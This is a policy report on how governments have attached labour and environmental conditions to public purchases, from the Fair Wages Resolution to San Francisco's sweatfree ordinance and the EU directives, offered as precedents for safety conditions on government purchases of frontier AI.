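# Ethical and green public procurement as models for conditioning government AI purchases

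## How governments attach conditions to what they buy

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services and building works by governments and other public bodies, including school meals, software, roads and warships. In 2023 it accounted for 12.7% of GDP across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, according to the OECD's *Size of public procurement*. The European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* (2026) gives a share of about 15% for the European Union. EU public authorities spend more than €2.6 trillion a year on procurement, but EU procurement rules govern only about €600 billion of it, according to EU Reporter's *Commission seeks views on the revision of the public procurement directives* (2025).

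Since the nineteenth century, governments have also used these purchases to ask suppliers for things besides quality and a low price, such as fair wages for workers. The standard history of the practice is *Buying Social Justice* (2007), by the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden. *Using public procurement to achieve social outcomes* (McCrudden 2004) calls it "linkage", because the government ties a social aim to a contract for something else.

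Governments now buy artificial intelligence too, and attaching conditions to these purchases might make AI developers more careful. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety condition is a procurement condition meant to reduce severe risks from developing or using frontier AI.

### One purchase from start to finish

Police uniforms are a common example in ethical procurement. The Carnegie Council's *Public Procurement with a Conscience* (2010) recounts that American campaigners against sweatshops made uniforms for police officers, firefighters and other public workers their first target. The 26 participants in an OECD pilot project on responsible buying of garments and textiles included the Norwegian, Danish and Swedish police (OECD, 2022).

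A public buyer (any government body that buys under procurement rules) first works out what it needs and asks suppliers what they can provide. It then publishes a call for offers, the rules for judging them, and the terms of the contract. It therefore has to write its conditions before the first offer arrives, although they take effect at different stages.

An exclusion ground is a fact about a bidder, such as a conviction for human trafficking, that bars the bidder from the competition. Buyers exclude such bidders before evaluating their goods, however low their price.

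The force then checks the remaining offers against the specification, which sets the minimum requirements. For example, the cloth may have to survive a certain number of washes, and the dye may have to be free of certain chemicals. An offer that misses any requirement fails, and exceeding one, even by a lot, brings no advantage at this stage.

A firm can earn points under the award criteria, which the buyer uses to compare valid offers. In a 2023 notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's website for public contracts, a buyer of police shirts gave price 50% of the marks, technical questions 20%, an evaluation of samples 20% and "social value", the British term for wider benefits to society, 10%. Suppose the buyer scores price with a common formula, in which the cheapest offer gets all 50 points and any other offer gets 50 times the lowest price divided by its own price. If one firm earns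 all 10 points for social value, its rival earns none and they tie on the technical questions and samples, the first firm can charge 25% more than the rival and still match its total score. If their social value scores differ by only two points, the higher-scoring firm can charge only about 4% more.

In September 2026, the European Commission proposed giving such criteria more weight. Quality, which includes environmental and social factors, would count for at least 30% of the score unless the buyer explains why it chose another approach, according to The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*. Buyers would still choose which quality criteria to use, according to the summary on Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law. A police force could presumably base the whole 30% on durability and security of supply.

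After signing a contract, a government buyer relies on performance clauses, which set duties the supplier must meet while carrying out the work. Under one British police buyer's terms on Find a Tender, contractors must register on an online portal and keep records there, and modern slavery will be discussed at contract meetings. Swedish regional governments go further in the contracts they described to the OECD. They reserve the right to follow up in the supplier's own operations and supply chain, and they set consequences for a breach, such as correcting the problem or paying a fine. These clauses depend on someone checking compliance months or years after the competition has ended.

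When a contract ends, a government can also ask for more in the next one. Ireland's central purchasing office set lower requirements for uniforms and clothing at first, intending to raise them in later competitions once it knew what the market could deliver.

### The uniform, the factory and the firm

A product condition is a requirement on the thing delivered, such as a limit on chemicals in a shirt's cloth. The buyer can check it by sending a shirt to a laboratory.

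A requirement on how a product is made, such as the wages paid in the factory that sewed a shirt, is a process condition. No laboratory can test for it, since a shirt sewn for a decent wage may be identical to one from a sweatshop. The buyer needs evidence from the factory but often cannot locate the factory. Only a limited number of the buyers in the OECD pilot could see where their garments and textiles came from. A single safety boot can have more than 200 components, made in several countries.

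A company-wide condition applies to more than the goods or services the government is buying. *From social justice to social value* (Wright, Conley and colleagues, 2025) describes how several British councils in the 1980s, including the Greater London Council, had suppliers fill in questionnaires to show that they complied with codes on race and gender equality. The codes applied to a supplier's employment practices across the whole company, including for staff who never worked on a council order. The councils had taken the idea from the United States, where the federal government had required contractors since the 1960s to set targets for employing ethnic minorities.

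The law treats the three kinds of condition differently. EU rules require a condition to be linked to the subject matter of the contract, so it must concern the purchase and not the supplier's general policies. American law sets its own limits on government buyers who use contracts to regulate.

The distinction matters a great deal for frontier AI because many of the severe risks arise while a developer is building and testing a model. A ministry buying an AI assistant for its staff can set product conditions on accuracy or on how the assistant handles confidential files. But thieves might steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the developer's servers, or the developer might use a dangerous model internally before any customer has seen it. The ministry would learn little about either risk by examining its own copy. Process conditions would cover how the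 developer trained and tested the model the ministry uses, like conditions on wages in the shirt factory. Company-wide conditions would cover the developer's other models, including ones it never sells, and are the hardest to fit into a contract for office software.

### Labour clauses from 1840 to 1949

Histories of the practice often begin with an order that US President Martin Van Buren issued on 31 March 1840, which set a ten-hour working day on federal public works. It is doubtful that this was a procurement condition. *Executive Order* covers persons employed on public works "under the immediate authority" of the president and the departments, which reads more like a rule for the government's own workforce than for contractors' employees.

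Britain's Fair Wages Resolution of 13 February 1891 is a clearer case. A House of Lords committee had exposed "sweating", work for very low pay in bad conditions, and the War Office had admitted that its own contracts had encouraged it. According to Hansard's *Government Contracts*, the official record of the debate, the MP Sydney Buxton moved that all government contracts should oblige the contractor, "under penalty", to observe the trade's customary wages and hours and not to subcontract work without permission. David Plunket, the minister in charge of public works, objected that nobody could build an ironclad warship without a dozen or more subcontractors. He offered a softer text without the penalties or the requirement on hours, which Buxton accepted and the Commons passed. It gave the government a duty to guard against sweating, to prevent abuses of subcontracting and to "make every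 effort" to secure the wages generally accepted in each trade.

Gaps in the resolution soon appeared. In 1893 an MP asked whether it bound the current government, and the Speaker replied that there was no penalty for breaking it, according to Hansard. By 1895 the War Office was putting the resolution into every contract. But employers and workers had never agreed a general rate of pay for making soldiers' accoutrements (belts, pouches and the like), so there was no accepted wage to hold a contractor to. The department's financial secretary told the House that it looked into wages for this work only when somebody complained, Hansard records.

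The United States set labour conditions for its contracts by statute. The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 requires contractors on federal construction to pay the wages that prevail in the area of the site. The Walsh-Healey Act of 1936 did something similar for manufactured goods, where "the area" is harder to define because factories in different states compete for the same order. The Department of Labor therefore often set one minimum for the whole country. By April 1941 it had done so in 26 of the 35 industries for which rates were fixed, according to *Labour clauses in public contracts* (2008) by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. During the Second World War, US government contracts for strategic materials from other countries also required sellers to obey local labour law and provide shelter, water and safety equipment. The government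 offered to pay half the cost of improvements in health and sanitation.

In 1949 the ILO turned these national experiments into a treaty, the Labour Clauses (Public Contracts) Convention, or Convention 94. A state that ratifies it must include in its public contracts a clause guaranteeing workers pay, hours and conditions no worse than those set for the same work in the same district by collective agreement, arbitration or law. The convention also requires inspection and sanctions, such as withholding contracts from firms that break the clause or holding back payments so that workers can recover unpaid wages.

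In 2008 the ILO's experts found that only about a quarter of the 60 states that had ratified the convention were substantially applying it. Several of the others thought they already complied because their general labour law covered contractors. But general labour law is not enough, because collective agreements often set wages well above the legal minimum, and the convention exists to stop bidders from competing by paying less than the agreed wages.

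### Why buy with conditions instead of passing a law?

One attraction of attaching conditions to purchases is that governments can do it quickly. Buxton told the House of Commons in 1891 that departments could adopt his reforms without new legislation because they already controlled their own contracts. By then, the London County Council and the London School Board had been asking contractors for a declaration on fair wages for two years.

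Procurement conditions also depend on consent, since a statute binds every firm in a trade but a contract term binds only the firms that choose to sign it. *Driving Sustainable Supply Chain Management in the Public Sector* (Amann, Roehrich and colleagues, 2014) uses a theory from organisational research to explain why suppliers accept such conditions. Under this theory, a supplier complies when the contract is worth at least as much to it as what the buyer asks in return. The government pays for the change it wants, and a firm that dislikes the terms can sell elsewhere.

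There is also a moral argument that the state should not pay for harm. In 1891 the MP James Stuart welcomed the resolution because the House had "washed its hands of all complicity with the sweating system". McCrudden makes a modern version of the argument. As Wright and colleagues summarize it, a government that hands public services to private contractors is responsible for correcting any increase in inequality that results.

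Supporters add that buying at the lowest price is hardly neutral. Buxton described two builders bidding for the same job, only one of whom intends to pay the going wage. The other wins with a lower bid and makes up the difference by paying his workers less. The MP William Cremer said that this was happening at Buckingham Palace, where one government contractor paid carpenters ninepence an hour and another paid sevenpence or a little more. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Purchasing Power* likewise complains that companies that protect their workers find it harder to compete for American federal contracts today.

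Opponents' first objection is that conditions cost money. Buxton conceded that fair wages would raise the initial price, but expected better work and fewer repairs to offset this. Cremer claimed that the lack of a wage clause had cost London's ratepayers £200,000 or £300,000 in badly built schools. These are advocates' estimates, and whether a condition pays for itself surely varies with the product. Good wages may well improve the quality of building work, though it is less obvious that they improve the quality of clothing.

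A related worry is that fewer firms will bid, which can raise prices further. Practitioners in the OECD pilot were most concerned about balancing strict criteria with enough competition, especially for small firms. The OECD concluded that buyers can manage the problem, for example by splitting a contract into smaller lots or talking to suppliers early. It based this conclusion on the buyers' own accounts and did not compare the number of bids before and after.

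The objection about who decides is harder to answer. In the 1891 debate the MP Edward Norris asked whether a committee, the head of the department or the unions would define the customs of a trade and judge whether a contractor had kept them. In practice the work often falls to unelected purchasing officers, who may know a lot about cloth but very little about labour relations in the country that makes it. They may also be pursuing a policy that the national government opposes. Most of the British councils that used equality questionnaires in the 1980s were Labour-controlled, and they were opposing a Conservative government that wanted contracts to go to the market. People who liked the councils' aims could call this local democracy, but buyers with quite different aims can use the same method.

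Relying on firms' consent also has a drawback, because a firm that finds a condition too expensive can decline to bid and carry on as before, which it could not do under a law.

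## Sweatshop-free purchasing ordinances in American cities

Seven American states, 45 cities and 118 school districts have adopted policies against buying clothes made in sweatshops, according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *SweatFree Communities* campaign. Only about 40 of the more than 190 policies on the campaign's list require suppliers to disclose their factories. Without that disclosure, a city cannot check who sewed its clothes or what the workers were paid.

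San Francisco adopted one of the strictest policies in 2005, but the policy relied on firms agreeing to its terms. Uniform suppliers refused, and within two years officials had exempted most of the city's garment contracts.

### The terms San Francisco set

From 2010 until a revision in 2025, San Francisco's *Sweatfree Contracting Ordinance* (2005) applied to goods contracts worth more than $25,000 and lasting more than three months. Its text covered goods of any kind, but the city enforced it only for clothing at first and added textiles such as sheets, towels and curtains in 2010.

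San Francisco's ordinance defined sweatshop labour as work under conditions that "seriously or repeatedly" violate local law on matters such as wages, safety, discrimination, union rights and fire codes. It also counted forced labour and abusive child labour. A definition tied to local law gives workers little protection where that law is weak, but the city also set some rules of its own. Overtime beyond a 48-hour week had to be voluntary, unless local law and a union agreement both allowed otherwise. Employers could not make workers take pregnancy tests or contraceptives, and had to pay at least a wage that the city sets each year.

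Inside the United States, the base wage must bring a family of three up to the federal poverty line on 2,080 hours of work (40 hours a week for a year). The employer must add another 20% in pay, health coverage or pension contributions. The City of San Francisco's *2026 Domestic Wage Rates Per Hour* (2026) uses a poverty line of $27,320, which comes to $13.13 an hour, or $15.76 with the extra 20%.

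For other countries, the city scales this wage by gross national income per person, using World Bank figures adjusted for local prices. Vietnam's figure is $15,850 and the United States' is $85,980, so the base wage in Vietnam is $13.13 × 15,850 ÷ 85,980, or $2.42 an hour. With the extra 20%, it comes to $2.91. The same calculation gives a base wage of 49 cents in Haiti and $18.62 in Qatar, the latter more than the city requires in the United States.

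Local pay does not enter the formula. In 2025, the legal minimum wage in the region of one Vietnamese factory that sews for San Francisco was about 73 cents an hour, while the city's standard for Vietnam was $2.21. The standard is also stricter than the ratio of incomes suggests. The World Bank figures account for lower prices in Vietnam, but the city's monitor converts Vietnamese wages into dollars at the ordinary exchange rate. A worker paid the full city wage could therefore buy considerably more than 18% of what the American worker can.

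Before starting work, a supplier had to give the city the name and address of each subcontractor and factory, and the rough amount it would pay each subcontractor. Only small subcontracts further down the chain were exempt. The city was to post the factory information on its website. The main supplier was responsible for its subcontractors' compliance, which made the ordinance a flow-down, meaning that the main supplier had to impose a clause on its subcontractors. Everyone in the chain had to keep payroll records for each worker and allow random factory inspections.

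A supplier that broke the rules owed the city $1,000 or 20% of the value of the goods concerned, whichever was greater. The city could also withhold payments until the supplier complied, end the contract, start proceedings to bar the firm from future contracts, or make it pay for training at the factory. The ordinance directed none of this money to the underpaid workers, whereas the ILO's 1949 convention provides for withholding payments so that workers can recover their wages.

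An eleven-member Sweatfree Procurement Advisory Group reviews how the city enforces the ordinance and can propose extending it to other goods. The mayor and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, appoint five members each, and the controller appoints one. Some seats are for people with experience in representing workers, in public purchasing or in human rights advocacy.

Finally, officials could grant a waiver, which allowed the city to buy from a supplier that did not meet the condition. They could do so if there was an emergency, if the only available supplier could not comply, or if no qualified bidder would comply and the goods were essential. The last ground caused the most trouble.

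### The exemptions of 2007

In July 2007 San Francisco gave garment suppliers five-year exemptions. These covered 77% of the city's garment contracts, according to controller's office figures cited in *San Francisco No Longer Sweat-Free*, a commentary in The Nation sympathetic to the campaigners. Officials said that there were "no compliant bidders" and that police officers and firefighters could not go without uniforms. They said suppliers objected most to the penalties. But many of the exempted firms also refused to disclose where their factories were, which would have cost much less than raising wages.

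The Nation disputed the officials' claim on three grounds. Los Angeles had offered to let San Francisco buy through its own sweatfree contract. American Apparel, which made clothing in Los Angeles, was willing to bid for uniforms, though a San Francisco official had dismissed it as a maker of T-shirts. And a city controller had said that the purchasing office could place orders as needed instead of granting long exemptions.

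The first two points do not show that a compliant bidder existed. Los Angeles required only a "good-faith effort" from its suppliers, so its contract could have provided uniforms without meeting San Francisco's standard. American Apparel was only a possible future supplier of uniforms. The Sweatfree Procurement Advisory Group had twice urged officials not to grant the exemptions, but its *Annual Report 2016-2017* confirms that no supplier could meet the requirements at first and that all garment and textile vendors effectively received waivers. The officials were probably right that none of their bidders met the standard.

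The controller's argument is stronger, because a shortage of compliant bidders in 2007 did not justify exempting anyone until 2012. The advisory group had been working with officials on one-year exemptions, which suppliers could renew if they filed plans to move towards compliance. The five-year exemptions gave suppliers little reason to change.

Los Angeles passed its ordinance in 2004, a year before San Francisco, and set a lower standard. It persuaded suppliers to disclose the addresses of more than fifty factories in countries including Honduras, Kenya, Bangladesh and China, far more than San Francisco obtained. A vague duty to make an effort is hard to enforce, but the city knew which factories to investigate.

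In November 2007 San Francisco began allowing its purchasing director to choose the "most compliant" bidder when no bid fully complied with the ordinance, as long as that bidder's price was no more than 15% above the best ordinary bid. Such a contract could run for two years, with a possible third if the supplier improved. It had to include a plan listing the supplier's failings and dates for fixing them, and the city had to end the contract if the supplier made no good-faith effort. In effect, the city had turned a specification into an award criterion combined with a performance clause.

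The purchasing office then built a 100-point scoring system. A supplier could earn 30 points for disclosing its whole supply chain and 15 for guaranteeing the city's right to inspect, so it could score 45 points without paying any worker the required wage.

A bidder could win a contract over firms with higher scores. By the end of 2017 the city had awarded nine contracts under the system, worth about $11 million in total. Alsco, which rented garments to the city, scored 100, while Galls, which supplied the police with uniforms and equipment worth $596,000 a year, scored 46.9. The Sweatfree Procurement Advisory Group explained that low scorers could win when more compliant firms failed on quality or price. It wanted the city to disqualify any bidder that answered "no" to important questions about wages, hours or labour rights, and to renew a contract only if the supplier's score had risen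 by at least 20%.

### Finding the factories

Scoring suppliers on disclosure made some sense, because cities had trouble getting even basic facts. SweatFree Communities' *SweatFree Procurement Forum for Purchasing Officials* (2009) records a conference call in which officials from nine cities and states compared experiences. Farshid Yazdi of Los Angeles explained that a city often buys from a distributor rather than the manufacturer. When the order is small, the manufacturer has little reason to tell the distributor where it makes the clothes. Monette McGuire of Madison, Wisconsin, said her city could not verify the information it received.

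Jeremy Blasi of the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), a labour-rights monitor that American and Canadian universities set up, told the officials that universities had met the same resistance in the late 1990s. Clothing brands had called their factory lists trade secrets, and Nike's representatives had told the University of California that the company might leave the university market. The universities insisted anyway, the brands stayed, and in 2005 Nike published the addresses of all its factories, more than 700 of them. Blasi thought trade secrecy was a poor excuse because competing brands often used the same factory. The WRC had recently investigated a plant in Honduras that made firefighters' uniforms for three rivals, Fechheimer, Cintas and Lion.

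Unlike a city, though, a university can license its name. Nike pays to put that name on sweatshirts it sells to the public, while a police department only buys trousers. Even the disclosures brands made for universities were not always accurate. Some brands listed their whole supply chain, so WRC investigators arrived at factories that made nothing for any university.

The disclosures that cities did obtain led to the first broad look at the uniform industry. SweatFree Communities, a network of local campaigns, took factory names from the public lists and asked labour and human rights groups in each country to interview workers. Lawson and Claeson's *Subsidizing Sweatshops* (2008) covered twelve factories, in nine countries, that supplied eight uniform brands. At least one factory employed children below the legal working age. Workers in several earned less than the legal minimum wage, and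 some said they would lose their jobs if they refused more than 100 hours of overtime a month. In at least two factories, workers said managers forced them to lie to the brands' auditors. One factory rehearsed for audits and sent the children home for the day.

The findings show that cities with sweatfree policies were buying from brands whose suppliers included sweatshops. They do not show what share of uniform factories broke the law, because the researchers did not choose the twelve factories at random. Lawson and Claeson pointed out that campaigners could investigate only because some cities and states had made suppliers disclose their factories, and that nobody could yet buy certified sweatfree uniforms off the shelf. They asked the brands to fix the problems at the factories instead of moving their orders elsewhere. SweatFree Communities planned a second report for April 2009 that would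 cover new factories and revisit some of the first cases.

Campaigners wanted cities to act together because small buyers had little influence on their own. In May 2010 SweatFree Communities and several governments founded the Sweatfree Purchasing Consortium, a membership body for public buyers. Members were to share monitoring costs, expertise and information about factories. They were also to agree on common standards, so that a factory would not face different definitions of a living wage from Milwaukee and San Francisco. A 2009 dues scheme set full membership at $500 to $10,000 a year, depending on a government's population. San Francisco, Los Angeles, Seattle, Portland, Milwaukee and Austin joined.

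Madison went further and wrote a contract that lets public bodies anywhere in the United States buy uniforms on the terms the city agreed with its vendor after a competition. According to The Nation's *How Local Governments Are Using Their Purchasing Power to End Sweatshop Labor*, a supplier that cannot disclose its full supply chain at the start must disclose more of it each year, and a panel of city representatives and labour experts reviews its progress. Suppliers also pay for independent monitoring of high-risk factories, but they pay through the city so that the inspectors do not depend on the companies they inspect. The rules had no firm requirement on living wages, the part of San Francisco's ordinance that factories have found hardest to meet.

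### What the monitor found

San Francisco's ordinance required the city to hire an independent non-profit monitor until its own staff could do the job. In 2007 the city chose the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), which already investigated factories for universities and Los Angeles. The WRC relies heavily on complaints from workers and local groups. This is another reason to publish factory addresses, because workers can complain to San Francisco only if they know they sew for the city.

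In a typical investigation, WRC staff interview workers at the factory and at places away from it that the workers choose. They also interview managers, inspect the building and review the payroll. The WRC sends the factory its findings with a recommended correction for each, and the factory replies with a plan. The WRC may return years later to see what has changed. It cannot punish anyone itself, so it asks the brand and the city's vendor to pressure the factory.

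Some companies did not let inspectors in. The Worker Rights Consortium (2022) reported that Propper, a uniform maker with suppliers in the Dominican Republic, had refused it access to factories in several earlier investigations. Los Angeles had asked Propper to allow access, and the city's ordinance required suppliers to cooperate.

San Francisco let its contract with the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) lapse after 2015 and suspended inspections for much of 2016 and 2017. The city's *Sweatfree Contracting Ordinance* web page lists twelve WRC reports on eleven factories from 2010 to 2025, but none dated between June 2013 and April 2019. A supplier could have won a contract, completed it and won another in those nearly six years without the city publishing any inspection reports.

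The evidence on whether inspections helped workers comes from reports on individual factories. Such a report can show that a factory had unguarded blades on its cutting machines and later fitted guards, but not how many of the city's other suppliers have unguarded blades. It also cannot show whether the factory would have fitted the guards anyway, because the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) does not track similar factories that don't supply cities. The WRC is also reporting on the results of its own negotiations.

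Two early cases ended without confirmation that the violations had been corrected. In 2010, the WRC found harassment and breaches of the rules on pay and union rights, among other violations, at Productora Clinimex in Mexico. The managers agreed to correct most of them, but the city placed no further orders with the factory, for unrelated reasons, and the WRC could not return to check. In 2012, the WRC found pay errors, sexual harassment and violations of union rights at ITIC Apparel in the Dominican Republic. ITIC promised to correct the problems but did not. Robinson Textiles, the vendor between the factory and the city, refused to insist that ITIC keep its promise, and San Francisco eventually stopped buying from Robinson. The Sweatfree Procurement Advisory Group recorded no benefit to ITIC's workers from that decision.

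### Dong Thanh, Vietnam

The longest case concerns Dong Thanh (called "Dong Tranh" on the city's website), a factory with 226 workers in central Vietnam. It sews for the American brand 5.11 Tactical. That brand sells to Galls and Banner Uniforms, which sell to San Francisco and Los Angeles.

In October 2019 the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) inspected the factory with a specialist in workplace health and found locked or obstructed exits, unguarded blades and needles, and none of the short rest breaks that Vietnamese law requires (WRC 2025). Workers who missed more than two days in a month lost their whole attendance bonus, even if they were on approved sick leave. The union's leaders were all managers or office staff. Guaranteed pay was above the Vietnamese minimum but below San Francisco's standard.

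Between February and July 2020 the factory sent the WRC detailed plans, with photographs of the work it had already done. It introduced two 15-minute breaks a day and fitted guards to its machines. It stopped cancelling a worker's whole attendance bonus over missed days and instead deducted only for those days. By 2022 it had also raised the bonus from 300,000 to 800,000 dong (about $35) a month. The two bonus changes lifted pay to San Francisco's standard, because the WRC could now count the bonus as guaranteed pay.

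The WRC returned in 2025 after a complaint about safety. Most workers were still taking their breaks, although two sewing lines worked through them. The machine guards were still in place and the exit aisles were clear. But the factory was again storing flammable gases unsafely and had failed to maintain its cooling system, and managers had taken back the leadership of the union. The factory had also stopped paying a legally required 7% premium for skilled work, leaving 58 workers on a starting wage that did not include it.

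Pay had fallen to about half of the city's standard:

| Year of WRC review | Guaranteed pay per hour | San Francisco's base wage for Vietnam | Pay as a share of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.92 to $1.00 | $1.10 | 84% to 90% |
| 2022 | $1.15 to $1.25 | $1.15 | 100% to 108% |
| 2025 | $1.08 to $1.15 | $2.21 | 48% to 52% |

The higher figure in each range includes the annual Lunar New Year bonus. The factory's guaranteed monthly pay in dong rose by less than 4% between 2022 and 2025, while San Francisco's formula nearly doubled the standard. If the city had left the standard at $1.15, the factory would have paid 94% to 100% of it in 2025, so most of the apparent collapse comes from the formula. The Worker Rights Consortium also blames the lost skill premium and the Vietnamese government, which did not raise the legal minimum wage in step with inflation.

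The WRC recommended that 5.11 Tactical, Galls and Banner help pay for the wage increase if the factory could not afford it. This seems fair, since the factory would have to roughly double its base pay and could hardly limit the increase to the hours its workers spend on San Francisco's uniforms.

San Francisco's purchase very likely helped bring about the repairs. The city's ordinance gave the WRC the factory's address, the right to inspect it and the money to go there, and the factory's plans addressed each of the WRC's recommendations. The WRC credits its engagement with the factory for the repairs. But its 2022 review was also for Madison and the Sweatfree Purchasing Consortium, and its 2025 review was also for Los Angeles. The Consortium's founders had wanted this kind of pooling. 5.11 Tactical also had its own code of conduct, and a brand that buys from the factory may matter more to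 its managers than a city two steps further away in the supply chain.

The factory did not accept every recommendation. In 2019 the WRC urged it to double its childcare allowance of 50,000 dong a month, about $2. The managers replied that four other factories in the area paid the same or less, and in 2025 the allowance was unchanged.

### MBI, Haiti

In April 2023 MBI Haiti, a workwear factory with about 1,500 employees, dismissed six of the seven leaders of the plant's branch of GOSTTRA, a textile workers' union. A few days earlier they had held a meeting during a break, and workers said a manager had filmed it. The managers said that orders had fallen and that they were cutting 53 jobs for purely economic reasons.

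According to *Cintas Offshores Unionbusting to Haiti*, by the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), a statistician put the chance of this happening without deliberate targeting at less than one in 10,000. If the factory had chosen the 53 names at random, the chance would be closer to one in 100 million. Layoffs are not random, though, and union leaders who worked on the same sewing line might have lost their jobs together. But the managers also claimed they had not known that any of the dismissed workers belonged to the union, and the WRC found that workers at the plant had been publicly associated with it since 2017.

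That same month the factory fired six leaders of another union, SOTA-BO. After the WRC and other labour-rights bodies judged the firings illegal, MBI rehired the six but paid only part of their lost wages. The WRC then pressed Cintas, the American uniform company that was the factory's main buyer. In November 2024 the factory paid the rest, more than a year's wages for each worker.

Cintas would not do the same for the GOSTTRA leaders. It accepted the factory's explanation, and almost two and a half years after the dismissals the factory had neither reinstated nor compensated them. Another large buyer, Workwear Outfitters, stopped ordering from MBI, which left one fewer customer to press the factory to take them back.

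San Francisco lists a Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) report on MBI dated 28 August 2025, so the city's monitoring covered the factory. But the SOTA-BO leaders had received their back pay nine months earlier, and the WRC attributes that payment to Cintas without mentioning the city, so there is little basis for crediting San Francisco's purchases. One group of workers received a full remedy and the other received none, although the factory, buyer and monitor were the same. The difference seems to have been whether Cintas chose to insist on a remedy.

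### Cutting back the ordinance

In 2025 Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, proposed simplifying the city's contracting rules by waiving the sweatfree requirements for contracts below $230,000, about nine times the original threshold, and abolishing the advisory group. According to Mission Local (2025), he believed that most garment orders were above the new threshold and that the ordinance would generally still apply. The city's 2017 figures support his view, since its nine sweatfree contracts averaged more than $1 million each.

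Mandelman could not find enough votes to abolish the advisory group, according to Mission Local, and the Board dropped the proposal. It passed the rest of the package unanimously in October (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *President Mandelman's Contracting Reform Act Unanimously Passed by Board of Supervisors*, 2025). The new law ties the sweatfree threshold to the city's "Minimum Competitive Amount", which is set elsewhere in the city's rules. The changes took effect in stages between January and April 2026.

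Later that October, staff of the Commission Streamlining Task Force (2025), which voters had created to reduce the number of city commissions, recommended eliminating the advisory group after all, arguing that city employees now had the expertise to run and enforce the ordinance themselves. In *San Francisco new commission struggles to shut down commissions*, Rodriguez (2026) reports with some exasperation that the task force was inclined to agree but backed down.

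## Green public procurement under the EU directives

San Francisco could write its own definition of sweatshop labour and its own wage formula. A city in the European Union has less freedom, because the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) determines what public buyers may ask of suppliers and at which stage. It currently applies to contracts worth more than about €5.4 million for building works, or €140,000 for most goods and services that central governments buy.

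The directive exists mainly to keep public markets open, so that a Portuguese firm can compete for a Polish contract on the same terms as a local one. Green public procurement, which means buying with environmental conditions, must be compatible with that aim. This can be difficult, because a condition that favours clean buses may also favour the local bus company.

### Environmental conditions at each stage

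As a minimum for every contract, Article 18(2) requires member states to ensure that suppliers obey environmental, social and labour law when carrying out public contracts. This duty covers EU and national law, collective agreements and a list of treaties. The list includes eight ILO conventions and agreements on the ozone layer, hazardous waste and long-lasting pollutants, but not the Paris Agreement on climate change. Giosa (2026) calls the duty a "mandatory horizontal clause". It adds little for a buyer who wants more than legal compliance.

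Under Article 57, buyers must exclude firms convicted of certain crimes, including corruption, fraud, child labour and human trafficking. The list does not include environmental crimes. Buyers may also exclude a firm if they can show that it broke the laws covered by Article 18(2), and a member state can make this exclusion mandatory. A firm can avoid exclusion by "self-cleaning", which involves compensating victims, cooperating with investigators and changing its organisation or staff. Otherwise, exclusion for breaking these laws can last up to three years.

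In 2020, in a case brought by the Italian telecoms company TIM, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a buyer may exclude a bidder because its subcontractor broke labour law. But the exclusion cannot be automatic. The buyer must consider how serious the breach was and let the bidder show that it is still reliable.

Specifications give the buyer more freedom. Article 42 allows them to cover how a product performs, such as how much energy a computer uses, and how it was made. A buyer can therefore require paper bleached without chlorine or electricity from renewable sources, even though other paper and electricity would work just as well. The requirement must be proportionate to the contract's value and aims, and the buyer must accept an alternative that a bidder proves is equivalent.

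Proof is a problem for a purchasing officer who knows little about paper mills. Under Article 43, the buyer can ask for a specific label, such as the EU Ecolabel, if the label meets five conditions:

- Its requirements concern only what the government is buying.
- Its criteria are objective, verifiable and non-discriminatory.
- Its owner developed it through an open process in which interested groups could take part.
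- Any firm can apply for it.
- The applicant has no decisive influence over the body that sets its requirements.

The buyer must also accept other labels with equivalent requirements. If a firm could not get any suitable label in time, through no fault of its own, it can offer other evidence, such as a technical file from the manufacturer.

The first of the five conditions excludes certificates that rate a whole company, such as B Corp. Some labels set requirements for both the product and the company, for example by limiting the chemicals in a product and requiring its maker to publish an annual sustainability report. A buyer cannot demand such a label, but it can copy the chemical limits into its own specification.

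Article 67 also lets buyers use environmental performance as an award criterion. The buyer must publish the criteria and their weights in advance and be able to check bidders' claims. The directive sets no minimum weight for the environment, and a buyer can award the contract on price alone unless national law forbids it.

Article 70 covers performance clauses. A city might require its office supplier to deliver in electric vans, take back packaging or combine small orders into one weekly trip.

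Almost everything about green procurement under the EU directives is optional, apart from the duty to obey existing law. Only 21% of larger contracts include environmental considerations, according to *Reform options EU public procurement*. Buyers choose the cheapest offer in more than half of procedures, according to European Court of Auditors figures cited in *Why public procurement must champion decarbonisation, innovation, and long-term value* (2026), a briefing by ECOS, an environmental group that works on technical standards.

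### What sector laws make compulsory

By 2020 the Commission had concluded that voluntary green purchasing had limits, and it promised minimum criteria and targets in laws on particular sectors. The Clean Vehicles Directive of 2009, which the EU revised in 2019, was already one such law. It sets quotas for clean vehicles that public bodies buy, lease or hire through transport contracts.

The quotas vary with a country's wealth and other circumstances. In Germany, 38.5% of cars and vans must be clean. In 2026, the quota rose from 45% to 65% for buses and from 10% to 15% for lorries, and these higher quotas apply through 2030. Until the end of 2025, a car or van counted as clean if it emitted up to 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, but now it may emit none from its exhaust. Gas-powered buses still count as clean, but at least half of the bus quota must be zero-emission vehicles.

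These quotas apply to each country's total purchases. A German town can buy only diesel buses if other German buyers make up the difference, unless German law sets the town its own quota. This lets a country start where electric buses are cheapest to run, but a bus maker cannot tell from the EU quota what any particular town will ask for.

The Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires public buyers to choose products, services and buildings with high energy efficiency for contracts above the EU thresholds, unless this is technically unfeasible. Laws on batteries, construction products and clean-energy technology also contain procurement rules, some of which depend on further decisions by the Commission.

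### The link to the subject matter

In disputes about buses, electricity and coffee, the Court of Justice developed the rule that a condition must be linked to the contract's subject matter.

In 1997 Helsinki invited bids to run its bus routes. Bidders earned extra points for each bus quieter than 77 decibels and for each bus that emitted less than 4 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, with a larger bonus below 2 grams. The city's own bus company won a route over Concordia Bus Finland, which had offered a lower price. Concordia complained that almost no company except the city's had the gas-powered buses needed to earn the points.

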